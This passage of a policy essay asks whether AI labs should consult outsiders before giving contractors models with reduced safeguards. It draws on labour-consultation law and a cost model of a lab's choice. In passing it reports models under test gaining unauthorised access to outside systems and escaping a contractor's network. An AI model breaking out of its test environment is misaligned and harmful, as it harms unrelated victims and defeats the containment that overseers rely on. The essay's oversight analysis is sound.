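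The EU's rules come closer. The Act requires labs to report serious incidents without undue delay, and signatories to the Code must send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on 23 July, so its deadline would have been about 28 July if the breach was serious enough, though reading a few hundred rows may not qualify. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although the Commission expects labs to manage a model's risks throughout its life. A lab could reasonably argue that a break-in by an unreleased research model falls outside the rules.

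None of these reporting duties falls on the contractor. In New York, the developer has 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Irregular could therefore have held evidence for months without triggering the deadline. Members of the public can report incidents to the state, so an evaluator or a victim could report voluntarily, but most victims didn't know anything had happened.

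A better rule would require the lab and the contractor each to report when a model under test gains unauthorised access to systems belonging to someone outside the test, regardless of the damage. With a 72-hour limit, Anthropic's first report would have been due around 26 July. Google's would have been due by early August, because Irregular told its customers in late July. The public heard about Google's case only in September. A regulator would have received reports from four labs about Irregular within about two weeks, and could have asked the firm for the total it left out of its own report.

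### The decision to outsource

None of these instruments requires a lab to tell anyone before it sends a contractor a model with reduced safeguards. In New York, a lab does not "deploy" a model when it gives a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model", so it doesn't have to publish a transparency report at that point. This exclusion is sensible in itself, because a lab can hardly report a model's risks before anyone has measured them. But the lab doesn't have to make any other disclosure instead, even if the contractor receives a more dangerous version of the model than the public ever will.

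The EU Code comes closest to making a lab justify its choice. In its report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a signatory must explain why it chose a particular evaluator or, if it used none, why an exemption applied. The contractor has usually finished its work by then. The explanation covers the evaluator's qualifications, but not whether the lab should have run the test on its own network.

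California's agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the groups will discuss the criteria for verification bodies rather than any lab's decision to hire one. The White House accord only requires that the directors' committee receive reports and make sure the company fixes any problems, though the committee could ask to hear about a contract before the company signs it.

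There is a serious case for leaving the decision to the lab. The lab knows what its staff can do, which contractors have the right expertise, and how dangerous the model seems so far. A long wait for an outside body to respond could lead the lab to skip a test. If the law imposed this delay only on outsourced tests, labs would do more of the work themselves and outsiders would see less of it.

OpenAI and the British institute had similar failures in tests they ran themselves, so outsourcing also isn't the danger that a law should target. A rule requiring a verified, monitored network for every test of a hacking model would apply to them as much as to Irregular.

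Regulatory approval of outside testers could also weaken a lab's responsibility for choosing them. If a regulator had approved Irregular in advance, each lab could have cited that approval after the break-ins, and the regulator would have had a reason to defend its decision.

That last argument works only if someone can hold the lab to account for its choice afterwards, and current laws mostly don't provide for this. Their reporting thresholds are far above the harm that occurred, and they don't require anyone to contain a contractor's test. Strangers who have no influence over a lab's choice of supplier also bear part of the risk. The case for the lab's freedom is much stronger against a regulator's veto than against a duty to notify or consult the regulator when a lab first gives a contractor a model without its filters.

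## Information, consultation and veto in other industries

A lab that had to consult a regulator before outsourcing a test would still be free to decide for itself. Similar duties in other industries have sometimes changed decisions, though some have been easy to ignore. Employers in many countries must consult their workers before they hand jobs to a contractor, and American government agencies must consult wildlife experts before they approve a dam.

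### Five levels of say

Suppose a company plans to replace its cleaners with a contractor. If the cleaners have only an information right, the company must tell them about the plan but needn't discuss it. If the company has a consultation duty, it must also ask for their views and consider them. A stronger duty would require it to seek their agreement, for example by negotiating if they offered to give up some overtime pay. The law might also make the company wait before signing the contract, and let a court review its decision. With a consent right, the cleaners could stop the company from signing.

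| Level | A law that embodies it | Can the decision-maker go ahead over an objection? |
|---|---|---|
| Being told | British employers must notify the government of mass redundancies | Yes |
| Being consulted | British employers must consult safety representatives | Yes |
| Consultation with a duty to seek agreement | British redundancy law, German law on major operational changes, American bargaining over some contracting out | Yes, if genuine talks fail |
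| Consultation backed by delay and court review | Dutch law on works councils | Yes, after a month, unless a court stops it |
| Consent or veto | German law on working hours and staff monitoring | Only if a conciliation board allows it |

Banks and nuclear operators also have to notify their regulators of plans, but those regulators can then use other powers to respond, whereas workers often have only the right to be notified.

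### What counts as consultation

A decision-maker who has already chosen can still hold meetings and collect comments. English courts therefore have a test for whether a public body has really consulted people. Stephen Sedley, then a barrister, proposed it in *Gunning*, a 1985 case about schools in the London borough of Brent. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014), the judges approved its four requirements. A public body must:

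1. consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
2. give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals intelligently and respond
3. allow adequate time for them to do so
4. conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision.

Lower courts had long used these criteria, but UK Human Rights Blog's *Consultation duty gets to the Supreme Court* (2014) notes that neither the Supreme Court nor its predecessor, the House of Lords, had ever approved them.

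The case arose after the government cut its funding for council tax relief by 10% and told each local council to design its own scheme. Haringey proposed to pass the shortfall on to working-age claimants, and asked residents how it should share out the cut. It did not mention that it could raise council tax, spend less on services or draw on its reserves. Only about 20 of the 1,287 responses suggested any other way to fill the gap. The court held that Haringey should have briefly described the alternatives and explained why it had rejected them.

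The claimant won, but the court declined to order a new consultation because it thought that would be disproportionate. A right to be consulted gives much less protection if a court recognises the breach only after it is impractical to repair.

Monckton Chambers' *R Moseley v LB Haringey* (2014) lists three purposes of consultation from Lord Wilson's judgment. Consultation should improve decisions by bringing in relevant information and testing it, spare people a sense of injustice, and reflect democratic principle. The last two can justify consulting people even when it doesn't change the decision. But when the decision is whether to send a dangerous model to a contractor, the main reason to consult is to find out what might go wrong.

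Conscientious consideration is the hardest of the four requirements to enforce, because nobody can see what a decision-maker was thinking. Haringey lost over an omission in its consultation document, which a judge could read. The *Gunning* criteria bind public bodies, but employment tribunals use very similar standards to judge whether private employers have consulted fairly about redundancies.

### P&O Ferries and British workplace law

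British employers must consult safety representatives in good time about changes that may substantially affect workers' health and safety, including new technology. After consulting them, the employer makes the decision. Enforcement has been light. An undated article in Hazards, a campaigning magazine, reports that no employer had ever been prosecuted for refusing to consult, although the safety regulator had issued improvement notices to several.

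The duty is stronger when an employer plans mass redundancies. If it proposes to dismiss at least 100 people, it must start consulting their representatives at least 45 days before the first dismissal. It must also try to reach agreement on ways to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number or soften their effects.

On 17 March 2022, P&O Ferries dismissed 786 seafarers without warning and replaced them with agency crew. In the Transport Committee and Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee's *Oral evidence* (2022), P&O's chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, admitted that the law required the company to consult the unions and told MPs, "We chose not to do so." He said no union could have accepted the plan, but when MPs asked whether he had put it to the unions, he said he had not.

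Consulting the unions would not have given them a veto, so their likely refusal to agree was no reason for P&O to avoid talks. Talks might also have produced a cheaper deal than P&O expected. Andrew Burns, an employment barrister, told MPs that British Airways and Centrica had recently consulted over unpopular changes and reached agreement for all or most of their staff.

Hebblethwaite said that the company would have closed without the new crews, and its owner, the Dubai-based ports group DP World, supported him. The unions never had the chance to test this claim. By 2024 France was about to require much higher wages on Channel routes, and Hebblethwaite told the Business and Trade Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2024) that the company could manage because its competitors would have to pay them too. His explanation is reasonable and doesn't show that he was wrong in 2022, but it suggests that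 there were alternatives to discuss, such as asking the government for a wage rule that covered every operator.

### What it cost P&O to ignore the duty

A tribunal could then award each worker up to 90 days' pay if the employer failed to consult. P&O offered the seafarers £36.5 million in total to settle their claims. Lloyd's List's *Law-breaking P&O Ferries set to escape penalties over seafarer sackings* reports that DP World covered the cost.

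Failing to notify the government of mass redundancies can also bring an unlimited fine. But P&O's ships sailed under the flags of Cyprus, the Bahamas and Bermuda, so the company had to notify those countries instead. It is unclear whether the fine applies to failing to notify them. P&O told them only on the day of the dismissals. The government opened two investigations. By May 2024 one had ended without action and the other was still open.

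Lawyers disagreed about whether the case showed that the law was too weak. Alan Bogg, a professor of labour law, told the Transport Committee and the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee that the cap on awards let an employer calculate in advance what breaking the law would cost, and pay it. He wanted uncapped awards for gross violations, and a power for courts to keep workers' contracts alive while they considered a case. Burns replied that employers almost never behaved like this because the existing penalties were serious. Both could be right, since a penalty that deters most employers may still be too small to deter one that expects a very large saving.

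Parliament later raised the maximum award from 90 to 180 days' pay from 6 April 2026, according to the IoD's *Employment Rights Act Policy explainer* (2026). The UK government's *Factsheet* says the increase will deter employers from deliberately avoiding consultation.

The doubled maximum penalty probably would not have deterred P&O. Hebblethwaite put the average pay of the company's Jersey seafarers at £36,000 a year. If all 786 earned that, the old maximum would have been about £7 million and the new one about £14 million. P&O paid more than twice the new maximum, although its offer also settled other claims. Hebblethwaite also said that the new crewing model cost about half as much as the old one. Halving those wages would save about £14 million a year, so the company could have recovered the doubled penalty in roughly a year.

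The higher cap should work better on an employer whose savings are small or uncertain. P&O Ferries CEO Peter Hebblethwaite told MPs in 2022 that he would make the same decision again, according to a letter to MPs from the unions RMT and Nautilus International (*Evidence session with P&O Ferries CEO Peter Hebblethwaite*, 2024). Two years later he said he would never make it again, but he also called it legal.

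### The Netherlands: a month's delay and an appeal

Dutch companies with at least 50 employees must have a works council, which the employees elect. Under article 25 of the Works Councils Act, a company must ask the council's advice on major decisions, including reorganisations, large investments and lasting partnerships with other firms. Outsourcing a whole department usually counts as a major decision. The company must ask in writing, while the advice can still have a real influence on the decision. It must give its reasons, describe the likely consequences for staff, and say what it plans to do about them.

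If the company decides against the council's advice, it must explain why in writing and wait a month before acting. During that month the council can appeal to the Enterprise Chamber, a specialist division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. The judges decide whether the company could reasonably have reached its decision after weighing the interests involved, even if they would have chosen differently. A company that withheld important information or never considered an obvious alternative may fail this test.

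The court can order the company to withdraw its decision and reverse the effects, but it can't take away rights that outsiders have already acquired. If the company signed an outsourcing contract before the appeal, the contractor could hold it to the deal. The month's delay gives the court a chance to intervene before the company signs a contract.

A works council can get the outcome it wants without having a veto. In 2003, Corus, an Anglo-Dutch steelmaker, wanted to sell its aluminium business to the French company Pechiney. The Dutch works council opposed the sale, and the supervisory board of the Dutch subsidiary refused to approve it. Corus asked the Enterprise Chamber to overrule the board and lost, so the sale collapsed. Because the board's refusal stopped the sale, the case provides little evidence of what the council could have achieved by itself. But a council's advice probably has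 more influence when someone else in the company has a veto and is willing to listen.

### Germany: negotiation over closures, consent over monitoring

German works councils' powers vary by type of decision. If a company with more than 20 employees plans a major operational change, such as closing a site, it must inform the works council early and negotiate. The Works Constitution Act separates talks about whether, when and how to proceed from talks about a social plan, which compensates workers for the effects of the change.

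Either side can take a disagreement to a conciliation board, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The board can impose a social plan, but it can't stop the change. An employer that goes ahead without seriously trying to negotiate may owe dismissed workers up to 12 months' pay, or more if they are older and have long service. P&O faced a much smaller penalty of 90 days' pay.

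In January 2008 Nokia announced that it would close its phone factory in Bochum, which employed about 2,300 people, and move production to Romania. There were protests across Germany, and some politicians gave up their Nokia phones. By April the works council had negotiated a social plan worth about €200 million, roughly €87,000 per employee, but it could not make Nokia stay, and the factory closed that summer.

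The employer needs the works council's consent on some everyday matters, including working hours and technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, the conciliation board decides, so neither has an absolute veto. Since a Federal Labour Court ruling in 1994, works councils have been able to get an injunction against an employer that acts without the council's consent or a decision from the board.

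A works council has more power over monitoring software than over a factory closure. The usual justification is that owners should decide what business to be in, while employees should share control over how they are treated at work. Outsourcing is hard to classify this way because it is a business decision that can also change people's working lives.

### The United States: bargaining until an impasse

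American employers with a recognised union must bargain over pay, hours and other conditions of employment, which lawyers call mandatory subjects. Contracting out is sometimes one of them. In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. NLRB* (1964), a manufacturer told the union four days before the workers' contract expired that it had decided to give its maintenance work to an outside firm. More than five years later, the Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first, and upheld an order to restore its maintenance operation and reinstate the workers with back pay.

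The ruling covered only cases in which a contractor's employees replace existing workers and do the same work under similar conditions. The court refused to extend it to every business decision that costs jobs. In *First National Maintenance Corp. v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning company had ended its contract with a nursing home after a fee dispute and dismissed its 35 employees there. The justices held that the company did not have to bargain over its decision to close part of its business for purely economic reasons, only over the effects, such as severance pay.

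An American union therefore has its strongest claim when an employer replaces one set of workers with another to save on labour costs, as P&O did, and a weaker claim when the employer stops doing the work altogether. Many cases fall in between, and the two sides may spend years arguing about whether they had to negotiate.

Even on a mandatory subject of bargaining, neither side has to make a concession. Once good-faith talks reach a genuine impasse, the employer can usually put its last offer into effect. An employer that wants to contract out work may be tempted to negotiate just long enough to reach an impasse, although the National Labor Relations Board can rule that it did not bargain in good faith.

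A union's influence comes from its right to be heard and, often, from its members' ability to strike. *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, a brief by the Economic Policy Institute, a pro-labour think tank, says that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protection against losing jobs to AI. People who have a right to be consulted but nothing to withhold may find it harder to win such terms.

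### Endangered species: advice that agencies rarely reject

The US Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to ensure that their projects are unlikely to jeopardise a protected species. If a project may harm one, the agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service. The service consulted writes a biological opinion, which can recommend a less harmful alternative. The agency then makes its own decision.

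*Bennett v. Spear* (1997) concerned an irrigation project on the Oregon-California border where two endangered species of fish lived. The Fish and Wildlife Service advised keeping the water in two reservoirs above a minimum level, which threatened the supply to local farms. Ranchers and irrigation districts sued. The government argued that the plaintiffs could not blame the Service for their losses, because another agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, would decide how much water to release.

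The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Justice Scalia wrote that the opinion was advisory in theory but had a "powerful coercive effect" in practice. An agency that rejects the Service's advice must explain why, and its employees risk fines and prison if they then kill a protected animal. If the agency follows the Service's conditions, it gets legal protection for the limited harm those conditions allow. Agencies therefore have a strong reason to follow advice they disagree with.

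The advice is powerful, but it blocks very few projects. Jacob Malcom and Ya-Wei Li of Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, examined 88,290 consultations between 2008 and 2015. They found no project that was stopped or extensively changed because the Service concluded it would jeopardise a species. Agencies may fix problems early because they know the advice would be hard to reject. The Service may also avoid conclusions that would make it unpopular. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that advisers can have real power without halting most projects.

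### Safety committees and injury rates

Individual cases can't show how much consultation usually achieves. British researchers have tried to measure this using injury rates. The best-known study, *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly et al., 1995), used a 1990 government-backed survey to compare factories that had joint safety committees with factories where management handled safety alone.

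One study estimated that factories without any consultation had 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees. The estimate was 5.7 lower where unions chose all the employee members of a safety committee, and 4.9 lower where there was a committee but unions chose none of its members. The British safety authorities later cited the study as evidence that union safety committees halve injuries.

That figure did not hold up when Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the results from the same survey. The original analysis used 42 variables to explain injuries at only 432 factories, and some types of committee existed at just 13 of them. With almost the same sample, Nichols and his co-authors estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 where management acted alone and 4.5 where unions chose all the employee members, a difference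 that was not statistically significant.

They then combined every kind of joint arrangement into one group. The injury rate was 2.9 per 1,000 with consultation and 3.4 without, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance. In a 1998 survey, the same comparison gave a difference of only 0.7 from a base of 16.3. The rates in that survey were much higher overall, probably because it counted more kinds of injury.

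Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Only unionised workplaces could demand a safety committee in 1990, and Litwin (2000), in *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain*, found that unions tend to organise in accident-prone workplaces. A dangerous factory with a committee could therefore have more injuries than a safe factory without one, even if the committee had reduced them. When Nichols and his co-authors adjusted the 1998 figures for this problem, they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without, but this was one of several tests, and others did not produce the same result. Representatives may also encourage workers to report injuries that would otherwise go unreported, which would make consultation look harmful.

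Later studies are more favourable. In *Trade unions, institutional mediation and industrial safety* (2007), the same three researchers, Tasiran, Nichols and Walters, reanalysed the 1990 data with better statistical methods and concluded that safety committees with union input were preferable to those without it. In *Workplace injury and voice* (2013), Robinson and Smallman used a 2004 survey to compare workplaces where unions negotiated over safety, were consulted, were only informed or had no say. They found that some participation was better than none, that more inclusive arrangements did better, and that it mattered whether managers and unions agreed about how much say the union had.

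Robinson and Smallman come closest to directly comparing different levels of worker influence. But their study relies on managers' and unions' descriptions of their own workplaces, and a well-run company might both involve its staff and have fewer accidents for other reasons. Together, the British studies give some support to the view that management shouldn't handle safety alone. They don't show how many injuries consultation prevents, or whether it would protect anyone outside the workplace.

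### Worker voice without control in Finland

Better evidence comes from Finland, where a 1991 law gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation in management. Firms and workers could agree on its form. If they didn't, workers could choose a fifth of the members of a board or management group. Most representatives sat on management teams, where they could speak but almost never had a vote.

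Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2024), in *Voice at Work*, compared firms above and below the threshold before and after the law took effect. The two groups had followed parallel trends until then, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the law. This design is much stronger than comparing factories that chose to set up committees with factories that didn't.

Labour productivity rose by about 7% in the firms that the law covered, relative to the smaller firms, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 14%. Workers were also about 14% less likely to leave for unemployment or other time out of work, which the researchers treat as a sign of fewer layoffs. The law had no clear effect on how many people moved to other jobs, and none on sickness absence. Firms did not try to stay below 150 employees to avoid the law, so they evidently did not find it very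 costly.

One explanation is that representatives told managers things they didn't know and helped them find alternatives to layoffs. However, Finland was in a deep recession for much of the period, so there were more layoffs to avoid, and the results might be different in better times. The study also doesn't perfectly isolate voice from power, because most representatives on boards of directors could vote, though shareholders' representatives heavily outnumbered them. The published version, *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2025), also reports that extending shop-floor representation to smaller firms in 2008 had more limited effects.

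The researchers also surveyed 111 worker representatives in 2020. A substantial minority thought they could improve cooperation or working conditions, but fewer than 5% thought they could influence decisions about outsourcing. Only a fifth of those invited replied, and the survey took place long after the period the main study covers. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that worker representatives who help a firm run better will also change its choice of contractors.

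### What gave consultation real influence

The Finnish results suggest that consultation can help even if nobody can enforce the advice, at least when managers are willing to listen. It is harder to make consultation work when they have already made up their minds. The cases are too few and too different to prove which safeguards matter most, but they suggest how each one could help.

Consultation has to begin before the decision-maker is committed. Fibreboard's union had only four days to respond, and P&O's had none. American wildlife law forbids an agency to commit resources irreversibly during consultation if this would rule out less harmful alternatives. A company that outsources work is committed when it signs the contract, but it may be committed earlier if it has already let its own experts go or promised customers a date that only the contractor can meet.

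People also need documents to give useful advice. Haringey's residents could not easily assess alternatives that the council had left out. Companies have some reason to worry that a works council might leak prices or business plans. Dutch and German law address this by requiring works council members to keep confidential information secret. That seems better than giving members so little information that they can only object in general terms.

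Requiring written reasons is useful because the decision-maker has to respond to the strongest objection, and a court has something to examine. But written reasons are poor evidence that the decision-maker had an open mind, because a good lawyer can write plausible reasons for almost any decision. They are more informative if the company has to finish them before it acts, because it can't adjust them to fit what happens later.

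A delay gives the people consulted time to challenge the decision. Burns told MPs that judges can do little for workers who first hear of their dismissal on the day it happens, because courts seldom force an employer to keep employing someone. A delay also gives the people consulted some bargaining power, since a company in a hurry may make concessions to avoid a dispute. They can abuse that power, but a fixed period, such as the Dutch one month, limits how long they can hold up a decision.

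Court review is most useful while the decision can still be reversed. Haringey's residents and Fibreboard's workers both won in court, but only the workers got an order undoing the decision, and they waited years for it. A Dutch works council can go to court, at the Enterprise Chamber, before the company acts. The Chamber reviews only whether the decision was reasonable, which leaves companies considerable freedom and answers the common objection that court review would let judges run the business.

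Finally, ignoring the duty has to cost the employer more than it saves. Britain ties its penalty to the workers' pay, which may have little to do with the employer's savings. If P&O expected to save £14 million a year for ten years, a one-off penalty of £14 million would take only a tenth of the gain. An order to reverse the decision, like the one in *Fibreboard*, could remove most of the future savings without anyone having to calculate them. But such an order becomes less practical over time, as the old staff find other jobs and the contractor becomes established.

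## Whether consultation without a veto makes a lab accountable

P&O Ferries could afford to break its duty to consult, and the leading AI labs are far richer. A similar duty might therefore do little to make a lab accountable when it sends a model to a contractor. Under Bovens's definition, a lab is accountable if it has to explain its decision to someone who can question it and may face consequences. Consultation provides the explanation and the questions but not, by itself, the consequences.

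The consequences need not include a veto. A court can make a lab pay for a botched test even though the court never had the power to stop it, and the lab is still accountable to the court. Consultation could work in a similar way if overriding the advice cost the lab something. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. Consultation forces the lab to give its reasons to someone outside the decision.
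2. That person can judge whether the reasons are good.
3. An unfavourable judgement costs the lab something.
4. The prospect of that cost changes what the lab decides.

If any of these is false, the lab can consult and then carry on as before. Consultation can also help without any pressure, when an adviser tells the lab something it didn't know and the lab welcomes the information.

### Secrecy and expertise

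Labs have a good reason to keep their plans secret, but they can consult an adviser without publishing anything. A proper request for advice about a hacking test would describe an unreleased model, the safeguards the lab had removed and the network where the model would run, all of which would be useful to a thief. Dutch and German works councils already handle confidential plans, and an adviser to a lab could accept the same restrictions.

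Permanent secrecy would weaken the third premise, because a lab risks less by overriding advice when hardly anyone knows about it. It would be better for the lab to wait until the test is over, then publish an outline of the advice and say whether it followed it and why. OpenAI did something close to this for gpt-oss when it recorded which outside recommendations it had rejected and gave its reasons.

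A lab with no duty to consult can leave objections unanswered. In ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine*, a DeepMind employee writes that Google dropped its pledge against military and surveillance AI without input from DeepMind's safety and responsibility team. Several hundred employees signed a petition against the change, which the employee says Google ignored. The employee supports the union, and Google might describe these events differently, but nothing obliged Google to answer the petition.

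Lack of expertise is a more serious problem for the second premise. Few people understand the most capable models, and many of those who do work for labs or contractors. A general regulator might approve a dangerous plan or object to a harmless one. This worry is convincing when the adviser has to decide how to measure a model's hacking ability, but much less so when the adviser only has to check whether anyone has tested the network. A competent network engineer can ask who ran the test and when, without knowing much about AI.

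Advisers who are both expert and independent are hard to find, because the evaluators who know most about models depend on the labs for access. A lab could consult one body for expertise and another for independence. This would take longer, but the lab would find it harder to dismiss both.

### What it costs to ignore advice

The third premise looks weakest when an adviser has no power to impose a penalty. Google's staff have often criticized the company publicly, with mixed results. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, recalls that thousands of employees petitioned against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2018, several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse.

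Later protests failed. Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested a contract with the Israeli government. In 2026 more than 600 employees asked the company not to offer its AI for classified military work, and Google made the deal anyway. Current and former employees told Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened their bargaining power. If they are right, Google could dismiss the objections more easily because it was less afraid of losing the employees who made them.

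Publicity still has some effect. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) describes how Sofia Liguori, a researcher who resigned over DeepMind's military work, made public an employment contract that barred staff for life from disparaging the company. DeepMind is now looking to amend such contracts. But dropping a clause costs it almost nothing, whereas giving up a Pentagon contract would cost it a lot of money.

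A formal warning could have more serious consequences for a lab than a petition. If an adviser warned the lab in writing that nobody had checked a contractor's network, and a model then escaped from that network, the victim could use the warning to show that the lab knew about the risk. This would make negligence easier to prove. A regulator or insurer could use the warning too. Consultation would therefore make existing liability more effective, even if the adviser had no powers.

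A lab's lawyers may tell executives not to ask for advice that could later appear in court. A legal duty to consult would remove that option, but under a voluntary policy a lab might quietly stop consulting on its riskiest decisions.

Commercial pressure could undermine the fourth premise. A lab that wants to release a model before its competitors may accept the consequences of ignoring advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so a lab can use another lab's lower standards to justify lowering its own.

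However, advisers rarely need to outweigh the whole value of a release. They are more likely to ask for another check on the network or a few more days, which is a much smaller sacrifice for the lab. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that employees had never had very direct leverage over Google. The researcher thought they succeeded by making controversial projects too burdensome to continue.

### A model of the lab's choice

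Some invented numbers can help to show how large the cost has to be. Let B be what the lab gains by outsourcing a test, p the chance that the test causes serious harm, and L the total loss if it does. The lab bears only a share of that loss, s, because victims bear the rest. R is the cost to the lab of overriding published advice, for example in lost staff or customers. A lab that considers only its own interests will outsource if

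B > s × p × L + R

Suppose B is $10 million, L is $500 million and s is 0.2, and the lab puts the chance of harm at 2%. Its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $2 million, so it goes ahead. An adviser then persuades it that the chance is 8%. The expected cost rises to $8 million, which is still less than B, so the lab goes ahead even though it now agrees with the adviser about the danger.

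| Situation | s | p | R | Cost to the lab | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation | 0.2 | 2% | $0 | $2m | Outsources |
| Consultation raises the estimate | 0.2 | 8% | $0 | $8m | Outsources |
| The adviser also publishes an objection | 0.2 | 8% | $3m | $11m | Stops |
| Consultation with more liability | 0.5 | 8% | $0 | $20m | Stops |
| More liability, no consultation | 0.5 | 2% | $0 | $5m | Outsources |

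Greater liability does more than published advice in this example, but only because the lab has the better estimate of the risk. With the original estimate of 2%, the lab goes ahead even if it bears half the loss. If it bore the whole loss, its expected cost would be $10 million and it would only break even. But liability gives the lab a reason to look for a better estimate, and it might pay an adviser for one.

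Without published advice or more liability, this lab stops only if it thinks the chance of harm is at least 10%. When everyone's losses are counted, the test does more harm than good if that chance is above 2%. Between those figures, the lab will outsource a test that it shouldn't even if it is perfectly informed, so advice that only informs it won't stop it. At 8%, for instance, the expected loss is $40 million, and other people bear $32 million of it.

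Consultation can still work on its own if the adviser finds a cheap fix. Suppose a $100,000 programme of network checks would reduce the chance of harm from 8% to 1%. The lab's expected cost would fall by $7 million, so it would pay for the checks even if nobody could punish it for refusing. Consultation would probably do the most good in cases like this, because many precautions for model testing cost very little compared with a release.

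Published advice deters less precisely than liability, because R doesn't automatically grow with the danger. With an R of $3 million, this lab holds back if the chance of harm is at least 7%. At 5% it goes ahead, although the expected loss to everyone is $25 million. Under liability, the lab's cost rises in proportion to both the chance of harm and the size of the loss.

But liability depends on someone noticing the harm and tracing it to the lab, and the first victims that Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. If a law made labs bear half of the losses but victims discovered only 40% of them, s would fall back to 0.2 and the lab in the example would outsource again. A disaster could also cost more than any lab could pay, and losses beyond that point would not raise the lab's expected cost. Published advice matters most when harm is hard to trace or too large to compensate.

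### The case against a veto

In the model, advice works as a veto once R is greater than B. American wildlife agencies come close to having a veto, because other agencies take a serious legal risk if they ignore their advice. The advantage of a moderate R is that the lab can still overrule a bad objection. If the real chance of harm is 1%, the expected loss to everyone is $5 million, half of what the lab gains. A mistaken objection adds $3 million to the lab's own cost of $1 million, and the lab still runs the test, which a veto would have stopped.

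A veto could also delay urgent work. This is a good objection to a veto over individual tests, but not to a veto over the choice of contractor, because a lab can usually choose a contractor months before it has a model to test.

Someone who can block a contract can also demand something in return for approving it. A union might hold up a testing contract to win a pay claim, and an evaluator might block a competitor's contract. The lab would also have a strong reason to get friendly people into the position. The same problems can arise with advisers, but advisers have less to bargain with because the lab can proceed without their approval.

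Even an honest veto holder would probably be too cautious. If an approved test goes wrong, people will ask why the holder approved it, but few will notice a test that never took place. The holder could therefore refuse too many tests, and the public might end up with a more dangerous model.

A veto would also make it less clear who is responsible, as a regulator's approval of testers would. The law could say that the lab remains fully responsible, but a judge or the public may still be more lenient if the advisers had approved the plan. Without a veto, a lab can't share the blame with advisers it overruled, but it can still cite advisers who supported its plan, so consultation doesn't avoid the problem completely.

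Strong formal powers can also go unused. According to Lovely, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. That was a much greater power than a right to give advice, but the board met just once, in 2015.

A veto could still be justified for decisions that could cause irreversible harm too large for anyone to compensate, because neither liability nor embarrassment would be enough in those cases. The usual testing contract doesn't seem to involve such decisions, although a power to halt a test that has already gone wrong would be easy to justify.

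### Lab staff and the DeepMind ballot

No law, published lab policy or union agreement appears to require a lab to consult anyone before it sends a model to an outside tester. Redundancy laws could apply if enough employees lost their jobs because of outsourcing, but lab employees don't normally lose their jobs when a lab hires Irregular.

Employees have come closest to winning any formal say at Google DeepMind's London office. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with their union. Only existing members of the union took part, though some headlines called it a vote to unionise. The Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) says management rejected voluntary recognition on 19 May and offered further talks through Acas, the British conciliation service.

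The talks didn't produce an agreement. On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that handles recognition disputes, to trigger a ballot. This comes from Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a WIRED report. The union's national officer for technology complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote would take place soon, without giving a date.

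The unions have a better chance of winning a ballot than they would have had a year earlier. The Central Arbitration Committee's *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025* explains that since 6 April 2026 a union has needed only a simple majority of votes cast. The old rule also required support from 40% of the whole group. In an office of 1,200, that would be 480 people, whereas 201 votes would now be enough if only 400 people voted.

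A union win is far from certain, though. On 26 November staff at the British studios of Rockstar Games, which makes Grand Theft Auto, voted 75.3% to 24.7% against recognising a union, according to Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026). A yes vote would have given them a right to be consulted about layoffs and the introduction of AI.

The demands at DeepMind don't cover outsourcing. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists an end to military use by Israel and the United States, the return of Google's old pledge on weapons and surveillance, an independent ethics body, and a right to refuse work on moral grounds. The employee writing for ZNetwork adds assurances about redundancies caused by automation. The organisers also told colleagues they want a say in how AI "is developed and deployed". That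 is broad enough to include testing contractors, but nobody seems to have asked for that specifically.

Union recognition wouldn't oblige Google to discuss contractors. The Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1* describes a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. The two sides can agree to add other subjects, but LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports an understanding that business strategy and corporate governance are out of scope. Employees told Steinhorn that management takes a similar view of their wish to refuse particular projects.

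DeepMind's staff may have more influence through their scarce skills than through the law. They have considered "research strikes", in which they would stop doing work likely to improve products such as the Gemini assistant. In the model, a credible threat to strike raises R even if employees have no right to be consulted.

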